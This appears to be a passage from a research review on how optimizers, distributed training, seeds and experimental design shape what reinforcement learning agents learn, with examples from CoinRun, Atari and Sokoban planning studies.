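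They then tested images. In one experiment, the network had to tell handwritten zeros, which had a red patch in the corner, from ones and twos, which had a green patch. The test swapped the colours. In the other, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Here the measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle:

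| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst combination | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same as the second row, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam did better throughout, but in the second experiment both networks mostly followed the digit. The last row shows that both had still learned a lot about the vehicles, though their original output layers hardly used this information. Similarly, a hidden layer in an agent could encode where the coin is even if the policy doesn't use it. Finding a feature in an agent's representation therefore doesn't reveal the agent's goal.

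#### Muon can help or hurt

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath argue that a bias towards simple solutions does not always make networks rely more on spurious features. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), they added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer, then tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where its position matched a different digit.

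When the pixel was faint, SGD gave better results than Muon on images without it, but when the pixel was bright, Muon did better. At the standard brightness, on images where the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often by the end of training, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. A simple classifier could identify both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed in how strongly each feature influenced the output.

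Dragutinović and colleagues explain this with a theory of simplified linear networks. Gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, and a feature of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified Muon grows all features at the same speed, but stronger features have further to grow, so each takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If two features have strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker feature as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

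SGD's order of learning protects the network from the spurious feature for a while if the real feature is stronger, but learning both at once is better if the spurious feature is stronger. This may also explain why Adam did better than SGD with coloured patches but could do worse with a pixel. One weakness of the comparison is that it uses each network's best accuracy on images without the pixel at any point in training, and a developer who doesn't know that the pixel is spurious wouldn't know when to stop training.

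#### The same optimizer in two tasks

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, give further evidence that an optimizer has no fixed tendency to rely on misleading cues. They trained small networks on artificial data with SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. In a vote task, the label was the majority of 17 weak signals, and a single strong cue agreed with it about 90% of the time. In a pair task, the label depended on how two signals combined, and the cue agreed about 65% of the time. At test time, the cue carried no information. The table gives accuracy on examples where the cue was wrong, averaged over three seeds:

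| Optimizer | Vote task | Pair task |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 35.7% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 24.7% | 83.4% |

In the vote task, Muon relied most on the cue, but in the pair task it did about as well as SGD with momentum and better than Adam. The tasks differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the change.

In the vote task, changing the training data had a larger effect than changing the optimizer. Overall test accuracy differed by about 5 points between the best and worst optimizer. Removing the cue from the training data raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points, to about 80% with all three optimizers.

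A clear advantage for one optimizer can depend on an unrelated part of the input. One kind of pair occurred in only 10% of the pair task's examples. On those examples, Muon reached 67.6% and SGD with momentum reached 55.6%. When Zhang and Liu kept the weights from irrelevant background inputs fixed at their initial values during training, both optimizers reached between 84% and 85%. They selected learning rates separately for each condition, so this compares tuned training procedures. The result suggests that Muon's advantage came from handling irrelevant inputs better, not from learning rare patterns better in general.

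### From classifiers to agents

These results would carry over only if an agent's goal depends on which features its network relies on. The maze agents support this for colours. "Move right" in CoinRun may be different, because an agent can press the same button most of the time without detecting anything at the end of the level.

The way agents collect data could also strengthen or weaken the optimizer's preference for certain features. A CoinRun agent that runs past a misplaced coin doesn't find out that the coin was worth 10 points, so an early preference for running right could reinforce itself. That would make differences between optimizers larger than in classifiers, which get the correct label for every example. Random exploration could instead shrink these differences by eventually leading all the agents to the coin.

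Differences in skill could also make it hard to compare the goals that agents learn with different optimizers. SGD trained the robot agents of Henderson and colleagues poorly at many learning rates. If an SGD agent kept falling into pits, a test would show little about its goal.

Some of the supervised effects are also fragile. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to continue number sequences with different step sizes. SGD led to a solution that also worked for a step size missing from the training data, while Muon and Adam did not. SGD's advantage disappeared when the team switched to the usual classification loss, added layer normalization, or included the feedforward layers that transformers normally have between attention layers. An effect that depends on such details may not appear in a PPO agent.

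Even if the effect carries over, its direction is hard to predict. SGD should favour whichever feature is stronger for the network, and nobody has measured whether that is the coin or the end of the level.

There isn't even a supervised comparison of this kind for the distributed setup, but a simple calculation suggests how the number of parallel environments could matter. Suppose 2% of CoinRun levels have a misplaced coin and each environment contributes one level to a batch. About 15% of batches then contain such a level with 8 environments, and more than 99% with 256. Suppose also that a weight gets its gradient only from those levels, in proportion to their number in the batch. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, which is large compared with the average when few batches contribute to it. The weight would therefore move by an average of about 0.37 times the learning rate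 per update with 8 environments and 0.92 times with 256. A weight with a steady gradient from every level would move by the full learning rate in both cases. Using fewer environments could therefore make the agent learn less from the misplaced coins relative to what it learns about running right. With plain SGD, this balance would not depend on the number of environments. The calculation ignores how the agent's behaviour changes the data, so only an experiment could show whether the effect is real. A factorial design, which trains agents with every combination of optimizer and number of environments, would suit this purpose.

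## How to separate training effects from task effects

When two agents trained on the same game play differently, the cause must be their training, including the random seeds. But a training method has many parts, and comparing the finished agents doesn't show which part was responsible. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes a public collection of trained agents that illustrates this problem. The zoo covers seven methods and 55 games, with at least three runs of each method on each game.

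### Seven methods on the same games

Five of the methods (A2C, IMPALA, DQN, Ape-X and Rainbow) train networks with gradients. The other two, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm, make random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score. All the networks have the same three image-processing layers followed by a fully connected layer, but their output layers differ somewhat.

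Such and colleagues compared the filters in the first layer, which respond to small patches of the screen. The gradient-based methods sometimes produced filters that resembled edge detectors, while the evolutionary methods produced less regular ones. Each network receives the current frame and three earlier ones. Networks trained with A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X had larger weights for the current frame than for the earlier frames, but those trained with evolutionary methods did not. Filters looked more random when a gradient-based method failed to learn a game, but skill explains only part of the difference in regularity, because the evolutionary methods produced irregular filters even in games where they scored competitively.

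Such and colleagues also added noise to the screen. Methods that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than methods that learn action values, but the value-based agents started with higher scores. An agent that falls from 100 points to 50 loses a larger share of its score than one that falls from 30 to 24, but it still scores higher. The team pointed out this problem and planned to repeat the test with agents of similar skill.

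One comparison of behaviour used a classifier trained to identify the method from a single frame of play. The classifier's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 across 13 games. If the test frames came from the same runs as the training frames, the classifier may partly have recognised individual agents. A stricter test would use frames from runs that were excluded entirely from the classifier's training data.

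The clearest difference was in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for air. In all three runs, agents trained with A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of air. The value-based agents played with more sophistication. The training algorithm therefore affected behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the agents had different goals. Surfacing lets an agent score more points, and the agents that ran out of air may simply never have learned this.

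#### Why the Zoo can't isolate the distributed setup

The methods differ in too many ways at once:

| Method | What it learns | Actors | Replay memory | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Policy and state values | 20 | None | 0.00007 |
| IMPALA | Policy and state values | 25 | None | 0.0006 |
| Ape-X | Action values | 384 | About 2.1 million transitions | 0.0000625 |

Ape-X may have avoided A2C's mistake in Seaquest because it had more actors, replayed old data or learned action values. The optimizer could matter too. More runs of both methods would give a more precise estimate of the total difference between them, but wouldn't show how much each cause contributed. A2C and IMPALA are more alike, but they still differ in synchronisation, correction for old data and learning rate.

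The Zoo's saved checkpoints are more useful for this purpose. Such and colleagues saved networks from the methods they trained themselves before training, after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours, after 400 million and a billion frames, and at human-level performance if the method reached it. Researchers can compare two of these methods after equal training time, after equal experience or at similar skill. They can't do this for DQN and Rainbow, because those networks came from another collection that contained only the final versions.

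### Designing a comparison

#### Change one factor

If an experiment changes several factors at once, it can't show which one caused the effect. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a student project, compared five agents on CoinRun and found that those with a curiosity bonus attended to more of the screen than DQN did. But the agents with the bonus also used a different learning algorithm from DQN, and one agent had a different architecture. Training PPO with and without the bonus would isolate its effect.

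In a distributed system, one change often forces another. Doubling the number of environments also doubles the batch size unless the rollouts are shortened. An experimenter has to choose between a larger batch and shorter rollouts, then run an extra condition to test whether that second change explains the result. Horgan and colleagues ran such a condition when they duplicated data in Ape-X.

An agent trained with a different optimizer soon collects different data. Comparing two online agents that use different optimizers therefore measures the optimizer's total effect, including its effect on the data. Training two networks on the same recorded stream, as in the tandem experiments, measures only the part that doesn't depend on data collection. Both measurements are legitimate, but they can give different answers.

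#### Tune every version

Comparing methods at the same learning rate can decide the result in advance, as it did for Adam and SGD on the simulated robots. Other shared settings, such as PPO's clip, can do the same. On one task in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect a safety limit, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a competing method.

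Each version should therefore get its own search, with the same number of attempts. Otherwise the version with more attempts is more likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 learning rates for one optimizer and 3 for another, with five seeds per rate, and neither the optimizer nor the rate affects the true average score. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the 20 averages will typically be about 0.17 too high and the best of the 3 about 0.08 too high. The first optimizer then appears better by about 0.09. Retraining with the chosen rates and new seeds removes this bias.

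In a study of agents' goals, the experimenter should choose learning rates by training score. Choosing them by how often agents prefer one object over another would select for the very preference the study is meant to measure.

#### Decide what to hold equal

Two versions can have equal amounts of experience, updates or computing time, or equal scores, but rarely all four. Each choice answers a different question:

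| Held equal | Question | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Which version learns more from the same amount of play? | One may have made many more updates |
| Updates | Which version learns more per weight change? | One may have used more data, or newer data |
| Time | Which version is the better choice on this hardware? | The answer may change with the machines or the code |
| Score | Do equally skilled agents differ? | The slower version may contribute only its luckiest runs |

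In the large Atari networks, Kron took about five times as long as RAdam to process the same number of frames. The comparison therefore favours Kron if both optimizers get the same number of frames, and RAdam if they get the same training time.

Comparing agents' behaviour or goals usually requires agents with equal scores, because an agent at an earlier stage of learning can otherwise appear to have a different goal. In Seaquest, a researcher could compare the final A2C agent with an earlier Ape-X checkpoint that has the same score. If both agents run out of air, the two methods may differ mainly in how far their agents have progressed.

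Matching agents by score can introduce its own bias. If all ten Adam runs reach the required score but only three of ten SGD runs do, the experiment compares ordinary Adam agents with unusually successful SGD agents. It helps to report how many runs reached the score and to repeat the comparison at a lower score that every run reached. The experimenter should also re-measure each checkpoint's score on new episodes, since a checkpoint that has just crossed the threshold may have done so because of a few lucky games.

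#### Use enough seeds

With too few seeds, chance differences look like training effects and real effects go unnoticed. The number of seeds needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which gives $n \approx 15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of seeds.

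*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning of language models, says that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds and detecting a gain of 2 takes about 100. Both figures are consistent with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5 points. The guide stresses that $\sigma$ must be the spread between independent runs, not the fluctuations along one training curve or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

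*CRAX* shows how unreliable small samples are. It used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed with more seeds. The interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to score similarly. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some agents never learned a useful policy.

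A standard interval for the mean score is $\bar{X} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation and $t$ depends on $n$. Its half-width is 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with 20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, recommends bootstrap intervals as often more robust, since scores may be skewed or contain extreme values. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. It can't make up for a tiny sample, though. With five seeds, a simple bootstrap interval for the mean is typically about a third narrower than the $t$ interval, and resampling can't reveal a type of agent that none of the five runs produced.

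*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to summarize scores across many games with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs. They pair it with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. The interquartile mean keeps a few extreme runs from determining the ranking, but it is a poor summary of agents' goals. If 17 of 20 agents choose an object in 90% of tests and the other three choose it in 10%, the ordinary mean is 78% and the interquartile mean is 90%. The interquartile mean excludes the three unusual agents, although they may be the most important finding.

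*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and no real effects exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20 and requires a p-value below 0.0025.

#### Vary different kinds of seed separately

Programs often use one seed for everything random, including the initial weights, the environment's levels and events, the agent's random actions and the order of the minibatches. Changing that seed shows how much agents vary in total, but not which of these causes the variation. The maze study had this problem because its seed set both the initial weights and the levels.

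Fixing one source of variance without noticing can also make a study look too precise. Suppose the variance between agents is 0.04, with 0.03 from the initial weights and 0.01 from everything else. The standard deviation is then 0.2. If every run starts from the same weights, the measured standard deviation is only 0.1, and the result may not apply to other initial weights.

To test whether initial weights or level sequences matter more, an experimenter could combine ten sets of initial weights with ten sequences of levels, for 100 runs per optimizer. If agents with the same initial weights resemble one another across all ten sequences, the weights matter more. Because each set of weights appears in ten runs, an analysis that treats the 100 runs as independent samples will overstate the certainty of its results.

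The effect of data order is harder to separate from that of the initial weights, because in online training the weights also affect which data the agent collects. Researchers can vary the order on its own only by training on recorded data. GPUs can also introduce small differences that no seed controls, so repeating a few runs with identical seeds shows how much variation remains.

Separate seeds also allow paired comparisons. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every version of its method and averaged the 50 differences between matched runs. In the versions with neural networks, the initial weights came from a separate random stream. Otherwise, a larger network would draw more random numbers at the start, and the environment would get different ones even with the same seed.

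If the results of matched runs have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and five pairs, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 0.13 to 0.09. But two reinforcement learning agents can diverge quickly, so the correlation may be close to zero and pairing may help little.

#### Test outside the training distribution

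Agents with equal training scores can have different goals, so the last step is to test them all in situations where the candidate goals conflict. The experimenter should use the same new levels for every agent and check whether each agent can still navigate them. Adding noise to the screen, as in the Atari Model Zoo, measures robustness, but it doesn't make two goals conflict. The experimenter should also choose the main test before seeing the results, because searching through many tests is likely to turn up some unusual preference by chance.

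### A worked example with two optimizers and two tasks

The effect of an optimizer can depend on the task. A factorial design, which trains agents with every combination of the factors, can detect this. The following numbers are invented. They give the share of tests in which agents choose object X over object Y:

| | Adam | RMSProp | Adam minus RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
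| Task B | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Averaged over both tasks, the optimizer has no effect. Yet it changes the share by 0.10 in each task, in opposite directions. The average effect of the task is 0.20, since agents choose X in 65% of tests on task A and 45% on task B. The interaction measures how much the optimizer's effect changes between tasks:

$$(0.70 - 0.60) - (0.40 - 0.50) = 0.20$$

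A researcher who studied only task A would conclude that Adam increases the preference for X, and one who studied only task B would conclude that Adam decreases it. Each conclusion would be correct for its own task. Zhang and Liu found a similar pattern in supervised experiments, where Muon relied most on a misleading cue in one task but not in the other.

With a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the standard error of the difference between two optimizers on one task is $0.2\sqrt{2/n}$. The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four averages, so its standard error is $0.2\sqrt{4/n}$:

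| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 5 seeds per cell | Standard error, 100 seeds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer effect on task A | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Interaction | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average effect of the task | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With five seeds per cell, the study has roughly an even chance of detecting the task effect, but only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the optimizer effect on task A. Researchers could easily conclude that the task matters and the optimizer doesn't. With 100 seeds per cell, all three effects would be clear. According to the formula for the number of seeds, an 80% chance of detecting the optimizer effect on one task requires about 63 seeds per cell.

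Running more tests on each agent doesn't replace training more agents. Suppose five agents per optimizer each play 1,000 test levels. Treating these as 5,000 independent results for each optimizer gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the difference on task A, instead of 0.13. The tests measure these agents' preferences precisely, but they give little information about the next agent someone trains with the same optimizer.

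The average also doesn't show how much preferences vary between agents. A share of 0.70 could mean that every agent chooses X in about 70% of tests, or that 70% of agents always choose X and the rest never do. In the second case, the standard deviation between agents would be about 0.46. Studies should therefore report each agent's results as well as the average.

The same design works for the distributed setup. Two optimizers, two numbers of environments and two tasks make eight combinations, or 160 agents with 20 seeds each. The experimenter can then estimate each effect, averaged over the other factors, by comparing 80 agents with 80 others. Training 40 agents at a baseline and 40 with each single change would also take 160 agents, but each comparison would be between only 40 and 40, and the experimenter couldn't measure interactions. At the maze study's 40 minutes per agent, 160 agents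 would take about four and a half days on one graphics processor. Tuning the learning rate for each combination would add to that time.

### From one trained agent to a claim about the task

Many studies of what agents learn examine a single network in detail. Other researchers can test whether the findings reflect the task or the training by training the agent again in a different way and checking whether the findings hold. Recent work on the puzzle game Sokoban is a useful example.

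In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without a built-in model of its environment could learn to plan. They studied a three-layer recurrent network that runs three passes of internal computation before each move.

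The investigation had three steps:

1. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from the network's activations in which direction the agent would later push a box off each square.
2. They watched how these predictions changed while the agent had extra time before its first move.
3. They altered the activations to see whether the agent would follow a different plan.

In the second layer, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given the board itself, including the eight neighbouring squares, reached at most 0.42. The decoded plans became more accurate with extra time, and the agent seemed to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues changed the activations to make the agent walk a longer route, it did so in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Changes of similar size in random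 directions worked in about 30%. These results are strong evidence that the agent planned and that its plans influenced its actions.

But this evidence is about one agent. The averages and error margins come from five probes with different random seeds, all applied to the same trained network. They show how reliable the probes are, but not how often a newly trained agent would learn to plan.

#### What other agents show

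Bush and colleagues also tested four other agents in less detail:

| Agent | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, nine passes per move | Sokoban | Evidence of planning, but little benefit from extra time |
| Nine layers, one pass per move | Sokoban | Plans clear in only some layers |
| A network without recurrence | Sokoban | Plans develop from layer to layer |
| The original architecture | Mini PacMan | Little sign of the original concept, but probes could read a modified one |

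These agents differ in architecture and, in one case, in the game they play. All of them were trained the same way, with IMPALA, Adam and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to zero. The tests therefore suggest that planning doesn't depend on one exact architecture, but they can't show whether it depends on the optimizer or the distributed setup.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) added evidence on random seeds in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a study of a similar Sokoban network. They found "path channels", parts of the network's memory state that mark where a box will move and in which direction. Clearing these channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. There were more path channels than other channels, but clearing a random subset of path channels as small as the other group still caused a drop of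 41.3%.

They then looked for the same mechanism in four more networks, trained with different seeds. All four had weights that extended a plan from one square to the next, though they had between 28 and 36 planning channels and the original had 38. Four successes out of four are encouraging but leave much uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 51% to 100%, compared with 93% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50.

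The two teams' results aren't fully independent tests of training effects either, because both teams closely followed an earlier setup by Guez and colleagues. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which also found plans with probes, trained the network that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed in detail.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the main research question, but withheld the earlier results. Over three attempts, the group recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings by Bush and colleagues, but not the finding that the network searches in both directions. This supports the original analysis but doesn't test the training, because the network was already trained. Chung is also an author of the original study.

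#### What would make planning a task effect

Finding the same mechanism with several seeds shows that one training recipe consistently produces it on one task. To attribute the mechanism to the task, researchers would have to change the recipe and then the task. They could train Sokoban agents with Adam and RMSProp, each in a synchronous and an asynchronous setup, and compare networks that solve equally many levels. If planning appeared in all four groups, neither optimizer and neither setup would be necessary for it.

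Even then, the architecture might be responsible. A version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes would help test the role of the task, because many mistakes would become reversible. If agents with the same architecture and training planned much less in that version, the difference would be a task effect.

In the nine-layer agent, probes found clear plans for the boxes only in layers 6 to 8. If changing the optimizer moved a plan to another layer, a probe at a fixed layer would miss it, and the experimenter might conclude that the agent had stopped planning. Experimenters should therefore use probes of equal size on every layer in every group being compared, and intervene on the plans they find to check whether those plans affect behaviour.

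Planning also doesn't reveal an agent's goal, since an agent can plan for many different ends. Taufeeque and colleagues did find a small mismatch with the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, but the activations that represent its plans don't seem to encode path length. The network usually takes the shorter path because its internal search connects that path to the target first. By exploiting this mechanism, the team made the agent choose the longer of two paths. Repeating that test on agents trained with other optimizers would show whether the mismatch is specific to this training recipe or more general.
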